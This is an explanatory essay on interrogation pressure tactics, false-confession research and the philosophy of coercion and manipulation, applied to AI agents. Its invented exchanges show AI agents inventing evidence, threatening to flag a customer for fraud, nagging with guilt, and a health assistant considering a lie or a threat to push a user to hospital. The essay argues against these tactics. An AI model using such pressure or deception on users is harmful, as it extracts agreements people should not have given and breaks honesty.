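# Interrogation Pressure Tactics and the Conduct of AI Agents

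## How psychological interrogation works and how false confessions are studied

Psychological interrogation uses accusation, sympathy, argument and sometimes deceit, rather than physical force, to get a suspect to confess. It produces true confessions, but it also leads some innocent people to confess. For about forty years, psychologists and criminologists have tried to work out which parts of the questioning cause false confessions.

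Psychological interrogation matters outside police stations because it works through talk. An AI assistant trying to talk a customer out of cancelling a contract, or an agent bargaining for its principal (the party it acts for) against a counterpart (the party it bargains with), can accuse, sympathize, invent proof and ignore refusals, even though it cannot lock anyone in a room. These are pressure tactics when they get agreement by making refusal stressful, seemingly hopeless or likely to have bad consequences, or by making agreement seem falsely safe, instead of by giving true and relevant reasons. Interrogation is a good place to study them because a confession, unlike most agreements, is a statement of fact that investigators can sometimes later prove false. The tactics may work the same way in a chat, but the size of their effect in an interrogation room is a poor guide to its size there,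 because a suspect in custody faces the power of the state while a customer can usually close the window.

### From the third degree to the Reid technique

From the nineteenth century into the 1930s, American police routinely got confessions by the "third degree": beatings with rubber hoses and other tools that left few marks, long isolation, and the withholding of food and sleep. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of the science for the American Psychology-Law Society, describes how police departments moved towards psychological methods after *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936). In that case the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions of three Black defendants whose confessions had come from beatings and were the only evidence against them. In 1967 a presidential commission called the third degree virtually non-existent, although physical coercion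 took place in Chicago from 1972 to 1991. American judges still consider whether a confession was voluntary, but they seldom exclude one that police obtained by psychological means, even deceptive ones.

The most influential of the new methods is the Reid technique, which John E. Reid developed with Fred Inbau in the 1940s. Their manual was first published in 1962 and is now in its fifth edition, and hundreds of thousands of investigators have taken the training. John E. Reid and Associates, the firm that teaches the technique, divides the process into three phases in *Clarifying Misinformation about The Reid Technique* (2012), a reply to critics. The phases are an analysis of the facts, a "behavior analysis interview" that the firm describes as non-confrontational, and, "when appropriate", a nine-step interrogation.

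The behaviour interview is a screening test. The investigator asks 15 to 20 questions meant to provoke telling reactions. One is who the suspect thinks might have committed the crime. The investigator watches for supposed signs of deceit, such as refusing to speculate, slouching or looking away. If the investigator decides the suspect is lying, the interrogation begins.

The interrogation opens with a confident accusation. In the outline of a Reid course on the Montana Department of Justice website, the interrogator refers to a file containing "the results of our investigation" and tells the suspect that they clearly indicate he did it. The suspect normally denies it. The interrogator cuts the denials short, answers objections and rejects alibis. He may also present incriminating evidence, which does not have to exist in the United States. Meanwhile he develops a "theme", a story that makes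 the act understandable, for example that somebody provoked it, that it was an accident, or that anyone on the suspect's salary would have been tempted. According to a summary by the news outlet Investigate Midwest, interrogators should offer justifications but never legal ones, and should support the theme with stories of other suspects who made similar mistakes.

Once the suspect has stopped arguing, the interrogator takes two steps that John E. Reid and Associates' *A Description of The Reid Technique* describes as procuring the subject's attention and handling the "passive mood". The interrogator then asks the alternative question, which offers two accounts of the crime, one repugnant and one forgivable. Kassin and colleagues give the example "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" Either answer is an admission, and once the suspect has picked one, the interrogator draws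 out the details and turns them into a written confession.

The firm says in its defence that although everyone in an investigation may be interviewed, very few people are then interrogated and accused. According to an abstract at NCJRS, a US government service for criminal justice research, the nine steps are likewise only for people whose guilt seems reasonably certain from the evidence. This defence depends on accurate screening, and the screening is weak. Kassin and colleagues report that laypeople correctly tell lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50, and that neither training nor experience improves this significantly. Answers to the behaviour interview's questions also do not predict guilt.

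Questioning a suspect does not reliably correct a mistaken belief that the suspect is guilty. In an experiment that Kassin and others published in 2003, some participants committed a mock crime and others did not, and the researchers led questioners to expect either guilt or innocence. Questioners who expected guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder. This made their suspects sound defensive, and observers who later heard the tapes judged those suspects guilty even when they were innocent.

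### Minimization, maximization and three kinds of false confession

The nine steps are meant to make denial more stressful and confession less so, because a suspect gives in when holding out looks worse than confessing. In maximization, sometimes called the hard sell, the interrogator makes confident accusations, rejects denials and exaggerates the seriousness of the offense to make resistance seem futile. In minimization, or the soft sell, the interrogator offers sympathy and excuses and plays down the seriousness of the offense, which leads the suspect to expect leniency for confessing. Many authors count invented evidence as a form of maximization, though its effects differ enough to deserve separate study. Timing also favors confession, since people tend to give more weight to the next hour than to the next ten years, and ending the interview brings immediate relief.

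Innocent people confess for different reasons, and Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted them in 1985 into a scheme that the field still uses.

A voluntary false confession is one made without prompting or pressure from police. In 2006, John Mark Karr falsely confessed in detail to the murder of JonBenét Ramsey, a child whose killing is still unsolved. Some people confess falsely because they want notoriety or cannot separate fact from fantasy, but a more common motive is probably to protect the real offender. In one survey, 17 per cent of young detainees said they had at some time confessed falsely to police, and about half of those said they did it to protect someone else.

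A compliant false confession comes from someone who knows it is untrue but gives it to escape pressure or gain a benefit. A well-known example is the Central Park jogger case of 1989, in which five teenagers confessed after lengthy interrogations, four of them on videotape. Each boy played down his own part in the attack, blamed the others, and expected to go home afterwards. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and they were not exonerated until 2002.

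In an internalized false confession, an innocent person comes to believe, at least for a time, that the confession is true. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. After hours of interrogation, and after police told him that he had failed an infallible polygraph test, he said, "This test is giving me doubts right now." He later said, "Well, it really looks like I did it", and eventually described a memory of cutting her throat with a razor, which he had not done. He was convicted, then exonerated soon afterwards. There is some disagreement about how deep such beliefs go. Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo preferred the term "persuaded" because the belief often fades once the pressure stops, but in an Icelandic case from the 1970s, five suspects kept believing their confessions for between a month and several years.

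Compliant and internalized confessions are the types relevant to pressure tactics, and they call for different remedies. Someone who confesses out of compliance accepts a bad deal but knows the truth throughout. Someone who has internalized the claim can no longer check it against memory, so asking whether they really mean it will not help.

### How many there are

Nobody knows how often innocent people confess, but registries of exonerations record false confessions among convictions later overturned because the convicted person was innocent. Kassin and colleagues give three sets of figures. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA testing, finds false confessions in nearly 30 per cent of American DNA exonerations, including confessions by co-defendants who implicated the exonerated person. The National Registry of Exonerations includes exonerations based on any kind of proof. It covers more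 than 3,600 American cases from 1989 to 2024, and in 13 per cent of them the exonerated person had confessed. The European Registry of Exonerations, which opened in 2024, had 136 cases from 20 countries, 37 per cent of them with false confessions. Among homicide cases alone, the shares rise to 61, 23 and 52 per cent respectively.

Newer counts do not change the picture much. A Michigan State University report (2025) puts false confessions at 15 per cent of the National Registry's 2024 exonerations. Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026), in *European exonerations*, count 51 false confessions among the 144 European cases now recorded, or 35.4 per cent. They warn against reading too much into the gap between Europe and America, because the European registry's founders all specialize in false confessions and may have heard of more such cases.

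Thirteen per cent is the share of discovered wrongful convictions that involved a false confession, not the share of confessions that are false. Calculating the second figure would require a count of all confessions and a way to tell which were untrue. Kassin and colleagues point out that the registries also leave out suspects who confessed but whose innocence came to light before trial, people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and so ended all scrutiny of the case, anyone who confessed to an employer's loss-prevention staff or in the military, and prisoners whose innocence nobody has yet proved. The registries may also include too many cases, since a few researchers argue that many of those listed are misclassified. The registries show that false confessions happen repeatedly, in many countries and in the gravest cases, but they cannot be used to calculate how often confessions are false.

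Reading a confession does little to reveal whether it is false. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has a database of 455 American DNA exonerations, more than 100 of which involved false confessions. Nearly all of those confessions contained details that, prosecutors argued, only the real culprit could have known. The innocent people must have learned these details from the press or the interrogators, or guessed them. In another study, researchers recorded prisoners making one true confession and one invented one, then played the recordings to students and police officers. Both groups did poorly at telling them apart, and the officers were more confident than the students but no more accurate.

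### Where the evidence comes from

In *False Confessions*, Farrugia (2025) mapped 230 studies and found 130 experiments, 89 surveys and 11 analyses of real cases or interrogations. More than half used student samples, and 137 took place in the United States.

Case archives show that a tactic was present when an innocent person confessed. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo assembled an archive of 125 proven false confessions, accepting a case only if the crime never happened, the confessor could not physically have committed it, the true offender was identified, or forensic tests excluded the confessor. Such a collection has no comparison group. If police accuse nearly everyone they interrogate, accusation will appear in nearly every false confession whether or not it caused any of them. Recordings of ordinary police interviews partly fill this gap because researchers can code which tactics officers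 use and how often suspects then confess, but the recordings rarely reveal who was guilty. Surveys provide information that recordings can't, such as why a detainee confessed or how often detectives say they offer sympathy and excuses, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to admit.

Researchers design confession experiments so that they know who is guilty, which lets them count true and false confessions separately. They accuse students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, or of helping a partner on a problem they were meant to solve alone. They then randomly vary the questioning and count how many students sign a confession.

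A longstanding objection to these experiments is that a student who risks a reprimand is nothing like a murder suspect. Welner and DeLisi (2025), in *False Confessions*, an article that the Reid firm carries on its website, argue strongly that staged exercises with volunteers cannot reproduce police interrogation or the pressures of a high-stakes investigation. Three findings partly answer the objection. Accused students show measurable physiological stress, they report not feeling free to leave, and a version of the cheating experiment with a threat of legal consequences produced similar patterns of confession. These findings don't make the percentages transferable to a police station, but they do support using experiments to compare styles of questioning, as the best available synthesis does. The low stakes of the laboratory may even be closer to those of an AI agent selling a subscription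 or settling a refund than to those of a police interrogation.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic review of the experiments, published by the Campbell Collaboration. It covers 29 independent studies from 1996 to 2023, mostly with American college students, and includes 81 effect sizes. The review groups the questioning into three styles. In accusatorial interviewing, the interviewer presumes guilt and seeks a confession. In information-gathering interviewing, the interviewer uses rapport and open questions to seek an accurate account. In direct questioning, the control condition, the interviewer only asks whether the person did it or asks for a signature.

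Their measure is the odds ratio. The odds of confessing are the number who confess divided by the number who do not, and the ratio compares these odds under two styles, so that 1 means no difference. Because few studies tested all three styles, the authors used a network meta-analysis, which adds indirect evidence to direct comparisons. If some studies set accusation against direct questioning and others set information-gathering against direct questioning, dividing the first odds ratio by the second gives an estimate for accusation against information-gathering, even though no participant in those studies faced that choice. The combined results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were these:

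| Comparison | True confessions | False confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial vs direct questioning | 1.33 (0.85–2.10) | 3.03 (1.83–5.02) |
| Accusatorial vs information-gathering | 0.55 (0.29–1.05) | 4.41 (1.77–10.97) |
| Information-gathering vs direct questioning | 2.43 (1.29–4.59) | 0.69 (0.27–1.78) |

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten innocent people and half of guilty people confess under direct questioning. Under the table's ratios, accusatory questioning would lead about 25 per cent of the innocent and 57 per cent of the guilty to confess. Information-gathering would lead about 7 per cent of the innocent and 71 per cent of the guilty to confess.

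The finding on false confessions is firmer than the one on true confessions. For accusation compared with information-gathering, the direct evidence gives an odds ratio of 4.62 and the indirect evidence 3.79, close enough to suggest that the two sources agree. The usual summary for true confessions, that information-gathering produces more of them than accusation, goes slightly beyond the data because the interval runs just past 1. It is safer to say that no one has shown that accusation produces more true confessions. It still might, since the interval for accusation compared with direct questioning extends to 2.10, but its estimated advantage has shrunk. A 2012 review by some of the same researchers found that accusatorial methods clearly increased true confessions over direct questioning, with a standardized difference of 0.46. With more than twice as many experiments, the difference is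 now 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The false-confession figures may be somewhat too high. A test indicated publication bias in them, apparently because of the comparison between accusation and direct questioning, so the true ratio for that comparison may be lower than 3.03. Results also varied considerably between studies. In one experiment, researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, some of them on the word of a false eyewitness, and none confessed. In another, police officers questioned 120 innocent men, and none falsely confessed. Fewer than half of the studies explicitly stated that the interrogators did not know who was guilty.

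Catlin and colleagues then split the accusatorial studies into four groups, which with the other two styles makes a network of six nodes. This is the analysis that anyone interested in particular tactics would most like to rely on. For false confessions it gave:

| Tactic | vs direct questioning | vs information-gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence ploys (false evidence and bluffs) | 2.98 (1.59–5.59) | 4.47 (1.46–13.68) |
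| Several tactics together, or other | 3.12 (1.37–7.10) | 4.67 (1.61–13.55) |
| Minimization alone | not significant | 4.0 (1.2–12.5) |
| Maximization alone | not significant | not significant |

The table inverts the published comparison for minimization, which was 0.25 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.83. Only two differences were significant for true confessions. Information-gathering produced more of them than direct questioning, with an odds ratio of 2.57 (1.38–4.78), and evidence ploys produced fewer than information-gathering, with an odds ratio of 0.37 (0.16–0.84).

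The paper rightly advises caution about the false-confession half of this model. A network model is reliable only if direct and indirect evidence roughly agree, and here they disagreed far more than chance would explain (Q between designs = 54.23, 11 degrees of freedom). For evidence ploys against minimization, the one direct comparison put the odds ratio at 0.35, meaning fewer false confessions from the ploys, while the indirect evidence put it at 1.91, meaning more. Four of the eleven direct comparisons rest on a single study each. Maximization alone looks almost harmless in the table, but only one study compared it directly with plain questioning, which is too little data to show that it is. The labels are also imprecise. Researchers have described more than 70 separate interrogation tactics, and papers often say "minimization" without reporting the words the interrogator used. The six-node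 model therefore cannot rank the tactics by danger, which requires looking at the individual experiments.

### PEACE, the working alternative

Outside the laboratory, police in England and Wales have used a version of information-gathering since the 1990s, following several wrongful convictions. In 1972 London police manipulated three boys aged 14 to 18 into confessions after the death of Maxwell Confait, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions three years later. The inquiries that followed led to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, in force from 1986, which required police to record interviews, allow detainees eight hours' continuous rest in every 24, and give vulnerable suspects access to an independent adult. Officers still sought confessions, some using a British manual adapted from Reid. The wrongful convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six, in terrorism cases,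 finally led police to change their method.

Police officers, psychologists and lawyers designed the new model together, and it appeared in 1992 under the name PEACE, for its five parts. The interviewer prepares and plans by working out what is already known and what is missing, engages the person and explains how the interview will run, and then obtains an account, mostly by asking open questions and not interrupting. The interviewer then closes the interview and evaluates what it yielded. The aim is accurate information, so an interview that clears the suspect counts as a success, whereas the Reid procedure treats continued denials as an obstacle to overcome, even when the suspect is innocent.

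Under the principles of PEACE, an officer need not accept the first answer, persistence alone does not make questioning unfair, and police may keep questioning a suspect who stays silent. Interviewers test the account against what they know and challenge contradictions with real evidence. In recorded interviews from the years after PEACE was introduced, officers used confrontation less often than information-seeking. Australia, New Zealand and Norway have adopted the approach, and Schneider and colleagues recommend that other European countries follow the Méndez Principles, an international guideline for non-coercive, rapport-based interviewing. Evidence from practice is more limited than evidence from the laboratory because researchers can count confessions in real interviews but can seldom tell which are true.

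Rapport is the easiest part of the model to abuse. Catlin and colleagues note that it can become a form of minimization if the interviewer falsely leads the other person to believe that they are working together in that person's best interest. Interviewers using either method can be friendly, so warmth alone in a transcript does not show which one they used.

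## What makes a pressure tactic wrong

A false confession is plainly a bad result. A customer who gives up on cancelling a contract, or a seller who accepts a low price, has told no lie, but may have given in for much the same reason as an innocent suspect who confesses. Explaining what is wrong in these cases requires an account of how pressure differs from persuasion, which philosophers have debated for half a century. It also requires some measure of what an agreement is worth when pressure has produced it, which the confession experiments provide.

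### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuading someone, as philosophers use the term, means giving her relevant reasons and letting her weigh them. Deceiving her means giving her a false belief. Coercing her, on most modern accounts, means threatening her into compliance. Manipulation includes much of the influence that falls between these categories, but it has no generally accepted definition.

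Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) framed the debate about threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his analysis: one person coerces another out of an action when he sets out to stop her, tells her credibly that he will make the action less attractive than holding back, and she holds back partly for that reason. But offers have the same logical form as threats. "I will hurt you unless you pay" and "I will give you a holiday only if you pay" both make the speaker's conduct depend on the listener's. They differ in how refusing compares with a baseline, meaning how the listener would have fared without the proposal. A robber's victim who refuses ends up worse off than if the robber had never appeared, while a traveller who declines the holiday is left as she was.

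The baseline is hard to choose. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but what we expect can be either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined an owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and the second answer is surely right. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the standard treatment, relied more on morality. He held that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and that it coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

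A moral baseline is useful in much milder cases too. A firm that makes every cancellation very difficult is not doing customers a favour when it removes the difficulty, even if they have come to expect it. David Zimmerman made a related point about offers. If an employer offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island and has also been stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman would call the offer coercive because the employer created the need that makes it attractive.

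Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, lists ten tactics that a man might try on a woman he has failed to persuade, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, making her doubt her own judgement and threatening to sulk. Philosophers have proposed three main accounts of what such tactics have in common. Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, usually because it is hidden. Others treat it as trickery that leads the target into a faulty belief, an unfitting emotion or attention to the wrong thing. A third group treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion. In a 1986 example of such pressure from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug because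 refusing would be awkward.

Writers on AI tend to favour the first account. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly undermining a person's decision-making, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it, more cautiously, as something that often operates covertly. Nagging and guilt trips are open, and the target usually knows what the other party wants. An evaluation that checked only for hidden influence would therefore pass an agent that asked a customer the same question seven times. The term "pressure tactic" includes open pressure but leaves out some things that many philosophers would call manipulative, such as a surgeon's choice to quote a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent death rate.

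It also leaves out intention. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate by wanting her way and being reckless about how she gets it. Michael Klenk argues that it is enough not to care whether one's method shows the target any reasons. Either view fits a sales system that comes to use guilt trips because they raise sales, although nobody designed it to. We can identify a pressure tactic without settling the hard question of whether such a system intends anything.

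### Three invented exchanges

A woman tells a gym's assistant that she wants to cancel. It replies, "You can do that now, but if you wait until 1 March you won't pay the £40 exit fee." This is persuasion, since the information is true, relevant and useful to her whatever she decides. Suppose the assistant instead replies, "Is this the example you want to set for your children?", and rephrases the question after each of her next five refusals. It has said nothing false and hidden nothing. If she stays, it is probably because she is tired of saying no or feels unwarranted guilt. This is not manipulation under the hidden-influence account, but it is a clear case of it under the pressure account.

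A man asks a shop's agent to refund a kettle that arrived broken. The agent answers, "Our photographs show it left the warehouse intact." No photographs exist, so this is deception. He insists, and the agent adds, "If you withdraw the claim today, I won't need to flag your account for fraud." If the shop flags everyone who claims, he is no worse off than he should have predicted. But he is entitled to claim for a broken kettle without being treated as a suspect, so on the moral baseline he has received a threat. The threat may not coerce him, though. If he can easily shop elsewhere, he has a reasonable alternative to giving in, and Wertheimer's second condition fails. If he tells the agent to go ahead and flag him, Nozick would say that no coercion took place. Neither result makes the agent's message acceptable. An agent's conduct is better judged by what it tried to do than by whether the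 threat succeeded, which may depend only on the man's mood.

In the last case, an agent buying parts for a manufacturer tells a seller's agent, "Another supplier has quoted 950. Match it or we'll buy there." This is ordinary bargaining if the quote is real, because the seller has no right to the sale and learns something relevant about the market, but it is deception if the buyer's agent made the quote up. The wording can't show which it is, because that depends on a fact outside the conversation.

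These cases sort the tactics but don't explain why they are wrong. Harm is only part of the explanation, since manipulating someone for her own good still seems to need an excuse. Many writers appeal to autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation, in courtship for instance, is harmless or even valuable. Claudia Mills's explanation may be the most useful here. She writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason works as well as a good one if it moves the target.

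### How much a confession tells us

Mills's remark has a measurable consequence. If a tactic gets people to agree whether or not they have good reason to, their agreement is weaker evidence that they had one. Confession researchers measure this as diagnosticity, the rate of true confessions divided by the rate of false ones. At a diagnosticity of 1, guilty and innocent people confess equally often, so a confession is not evidence of guilt.

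Until 2005, the standard experiment was the computer-crash one, which could not measure diagnosticity because every student in it was innocent. Some students may also have wondered whether they had pressed the key. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) devised an experiment in which some participants were guilty and the act was deliberate. They paired each of 330 undergraduates with a young woman who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. The two solved some logic problems together and had to solve others separately. In the guilty condition, the woman asked for help with one of the solo problems, and most students gave it. In the innocent condition, she did not ask.

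An experimenter who did not know which condition the student was in then questioned the student in a small, bare, windowless room. He said that the two had given the same wrong answer, accused the student of sharing it, and said that the professor in charge was upset and might treat the matter as cheating. He asked the student to sign a confession and, if the student refused, repeated the script up to three more times.

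The researchers randomly varied two additions to this script. With minimization, the experimenter expressed sympathy, offered excuses such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was", and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. With the deal, he said that signing would probably settle things quickly, and that the student would keep the day's research credit but have to return for another session without credit. If the student refused, he said, he would call in the professor, who would handle the matter as he saw fit. He told students who weren't offered the deal that he would call the professor whether or not they signed.

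The analysis left out 14 students who had become suspicious, 18 who did not behave as the guilty condition required, and two who asked to leave. The other 296 confessed at these rates:

| Condition | True confessions | False confessions | Diagnosticity | Chance of guilt after a confession, at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 88% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 84% |
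| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 82% |
| Minimization and deal | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 67% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of guilt before a confession by the diagnosticity to give the odds after it. Suppose 100 guilty and 100 innocent students are accused. With no tactic, 46 guilty and 6 innocent students sign a confession, so 88 per cent of those who sign (46/52) are guilty. With both tactics, 87 guilty and 43 innocent students sign, and the share falls to 67 per cent (87/130). These shares depend heavily on the starting odds. If only one in five accused students is guilty, the share is 66 per cent with no tactic and 34 per cent with both.

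The statistics support less than the table suggests. Guilt, minimization and the deal each raised the confession rate significantly, but no interaction among them was close to significant (every p-value was at least 0.48). The experiment therefore did not establish that either tactic works more strongly on innocent people than on guilty ones, or that the two together do more than their separate effects would predict. The fall in the ratio from 7.67 to 2.02 describes these students, but the researchers did not test it. The 7.67 is also fragile, because there were about 37 students in each cell. The 6 per cent is therefore about two people, and one more false confession would have brought the ratio below 6.

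Some of the fall in diagnosticity is arithmetic. A tactic that tripled everyone's odds of confessing, guilty or innocent, would raise the guilty rate from 46 to 72 per cent and the innocent rate from 6 to 16 per cent. Diagnosticity would drop to about 4.5 because the guilty rate has less room to grow. The ratio can therefore fall without any interaction between guilt and the tactic, and a tactic can weaken the evidence even if it raises the odds of confessing equally for guilty and innocent people.

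One could also reasonably judge the tactics by how many students they classify correctly. If every signature is treated as guilt and every refusal as innocence, and half the students are guilty, the plain accusation classifies 70 per cent correctly, minimization about 82 per cent, and both tactics together 72 per cent. Minimization does well by this measure because it catches so many more of the guilty. Anyone who thinks that missing a guilty person is as bad as getting a false confession could therefore prefer it. Diagnosticity is the better guide where acting on a mistaken yes does more damage than missing a justified one. That is the usual view of criminal convictions, and it is true of many requests an AI agent makes, since a customer who wrongly declines an upgrade can generally buy it later. The wider experimental literature also suggests that open, information-gathering questions raise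 true confessions without a matching rise in false ones, so one need not choose between catching the guilty and protecting the innocent.

The students also rated how much pressure they had felt, from 0 to 10. Minimization raised the average rating among innocent students from 3.45 to 5.24 but made no significant difference among guilty ones. The deal did not significantly change either group's ratings, although it increased confessions in both. Russano and colleagues infer that people may not notice what is influencing them. If a company checked its agent by asking customers whether they had felt pressured, it could therefore miss tactics that had influenced them.

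### From suspects to users

The argument that AI agents should not use these tactics has four premises:

1. The tactics move people who should not agree as well as people who should.
2. They work through relief or false belief, not through reasons for agreeing.
3. An agent usually cannot tell which of the people it talks to should agree.
4. An agent has advantages of stamina, skill and scale over a human who uses the same tactics.

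An agent that uses pressure will therefore collect agreements that people should not have given, perhaps a great many, and will be unable to tell them from the rest. To conclude that the agent acts wrongly, we must add that it is wrong to get agreement this way when the other party bears the consequences of the mistakes. A seller can normally leave buyers to decide what suits them, but this assumes that they are able to decide, and pressure interferes with the judgement the seller is relying on.

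The objection that laboratory studies are too unlike police interrogation concerns the first premise. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski add that a script cannot reproduce how a real interrogator and suspect continually adjust to each other, and that no empirical study has shown that moral excuses lead innocent people to confess to a major crime. They also point out that one team called its experiment low-stakes in its paper's abstract and highly realistic in the conclusion. The Reid company hosts a copy of their review and sells the disputed training, which is a reason to read the review closely. However, the complaint that most of the subjects are students is accurate.

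Kassin and colleagues answer that the case against the tactics never depended on experiments alone, since real cases, recordings, surveys and general research on influence support the same conclusion. Russano and colleagues expected confession rates to be lower in real cases and claimed only that the same psychological processes operate there. The critics' own concessions are stronger support than these replies for the first premise, which is only that the tactics move some people who should not agree. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski accept that false claims about failed polygraph tests have caused innocent suspects to confess, and they connect some confirmed false confessions with threats of the death penalty. The premise therefore holds for false evidence and threats even on the critics' view, and the real dispute is about minimization.

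For AI agents, the gap in stakes matters less, but the difference in setting matters more. The student faced a man in a small room, while a customer reads text on a screen. That could weaken the effect considerably, so the experiments are a guide to its direction but not its size.

A second objection to the same premise is that users are not in custody and can leave. Strictly speaking, the same was true of Russano's students, and the experimenter stopped at once when two of them said they wanted to go. The tactics can therefore work on people who are free to leave, although students in such experiments often report not feeling free to leave, and the tactics may well depend on that feeling. According to Kassin and colleagues, similar processes operate when shops question employees about theft and when schools question pupils.

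How well the option to leave protects a user depends on what she would lose by leaving. She can close the window on a sales pitch and lose nothing, but if she is trying to get a refund, a benefit payment or a medical appointment, she loses what she came for. The philosopher Joan McGregor says coercive power exists when the weaker party has nowhere else to go and the stronger party influences whether something bad happens to her. Being able to leave also does little to protect a user from a lie, because someone who has been convinced that she owes money sees no reason to leave. So the objection succeeds for mild pressure on people with easy alternatives, but it largely fails where the agent controls something they need.

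The second premise is too simple. An innocent student who took the deal was responding to a reason, and arguably a good one, since the student knew what an extra session would involve but not what an angry professor might do. Massimo Renzo makes the same point about manipulation generally, which he thinks exploits our capacity to respond to reasons rather than switching it off. The premise should be that the tactics supply reasons for saying yes that have no bearing on whether yes is the right answer. Whether the student cheated doesn't depend on the professor's temper, and a sixth request is tedious whether or not the gym is worth the money.

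A seller also creates a discount to get agreement, but the discount bears on whether to buy because it changes the deal. A customer who declines it is no worse off than before, whereas each refusal leaves a nagged customer worse off. The premise holds once it allows for this difference, but it then depends on the choice of baseline, and some cases will be disputed, such as a discount that expires in ten minutes for no reason except to hurry the customer.

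One objection to the third premise is that agents sometimes do know whether someone should agree. A lender's agent, for example, may have the signed contract and a record of the missed payments. But an agent with good grounds for thinking that someone should agree can present them, so it has less excuse for pressure. In sales and negotiation, whether someone should agree also often depends on her budget, plans and tastes, which she knows better than the agent does. If an upgrade suits one customer in five, and if customers responded as Russano's students did, which is purely an assumption, 66 per cent of sales made without pressure would go to customers it suits, compared with 34 per cent of sales made with pressure.

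If the agent knows that a person ought to do something and pressures her into doing it, the argument from mistaken agreements no longer applies. Mills's complaint still does, because the agent is operating her like a lever instead of dealing with her as a person. That complaint may not apply when the other party is also an AI agent, but the argument from mistaken agreements does, since a bad deal between two agents still binds the people or companies they represent.

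The fourth premise's claims about stamina and scale need little defence. Software does not get tired or embarrassed, and one model can hold very many conversations at once. If an agent has a million conversations a year and pressure adds one percentage point to the rate of mistaken agreements, 10,000 more people agree to something they should have refused. The claim about skill is less certain. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that models may pick up manipulative strategies from the human writing they learn from and reproduce them without instruction, which is a reason to expect some competence. But researchers have barely tested coercion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found no earlier work that measured coercion as a separate ability among interacting AI agents, and notes that voicing a threat is only one component of that ability.

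Scale also has advantages. A company can correct one model more easily than it can retrain ten thousand salespeople, and users may soon have tireless agents of their own. But these points affect only how much harm pressure does and how easily someone can stop it. Even if the fourth premise were false, the other three would apply to an AI agent just as they apply to a human salesman, whose fatigue does not entitle him to invent evidence.

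### Pressure for a good end

A man tells a health assistant that he has chest pain and is going to sleep it off. The assistant could falsely tell him that his watch has detected a heart attack, or threaten that unless he goes to hospital, it will message his daughter that he has given up on her. If either tactic would save his life, objecting to it can seem squeamish.

Few philosophers would rule out manipulation absolutely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation discusses an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and a friend who manipulates a woman out of returning to an abusive partner. Both seem justified. On one view, manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it, so the interrogator does right but should have used an honest method if one would have worked. On another view,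 manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and in a case like the bomb the presumption disappears, so the interrogator has nothing to regret. Baron combines these views, holding that the presumption sometimes disappears, as with a feint in sport, but that in other cases the wrong remains and something more important outweighs it.

Even on the permissive views, the lie about the watch is justified only if the man is really in danger, honest urgency has failed, the lie is likely to work, and there is no better option, such as offering to call an ambulance. An assistant will rarely know all of this, but it can say truthfully and bluntly that chest pain may mean a heart attack and that waiting could kill him. Frightening someone with a relevant truth is not a pressure tactic, any more than a graphic warning about smoking is. This is probably much of what people have in mind when they defend pressure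 in emergencies.

It is also not obvious that pressure works better. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski themselves cite a study of murderers and sexual offenders in which those who felt respected during questioning were nearly six times more likely to admit their crimes. The study cannot show that respect caused the admissions, since offenders who had already decided to talk may have received better treatment, but it does not support the idea that difficult cases require harsh methods.

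An assistant's choice is also a policy, because it will respond in much the same way to everyone who describes the same symptoms. Many of them will have something minor, so a lie that sends one man to hospital in time will send others there for nothing. Once people learn that the assistant invents readings, they also have reason to doubt the real ones. The four premises support a strong presumption against pressure, but they don't prove that the lie would be wrong in the single case where it saves a life and nothing else could. A rule without exceptions requires the further premise that an agent looking for exceptions would misjudge them often enough to do more harm than the rule does.

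## Minimization: sympathy and excuses that imply leniency

Minimization is the hardest pressure tactic to object to because it sounds kind. The interrogator offers sympathy and excuses, makes no threats, and may never say anything false about the law. Critics of confession research still dispute the tactic's dangers.

### How an excuse turns into a promise

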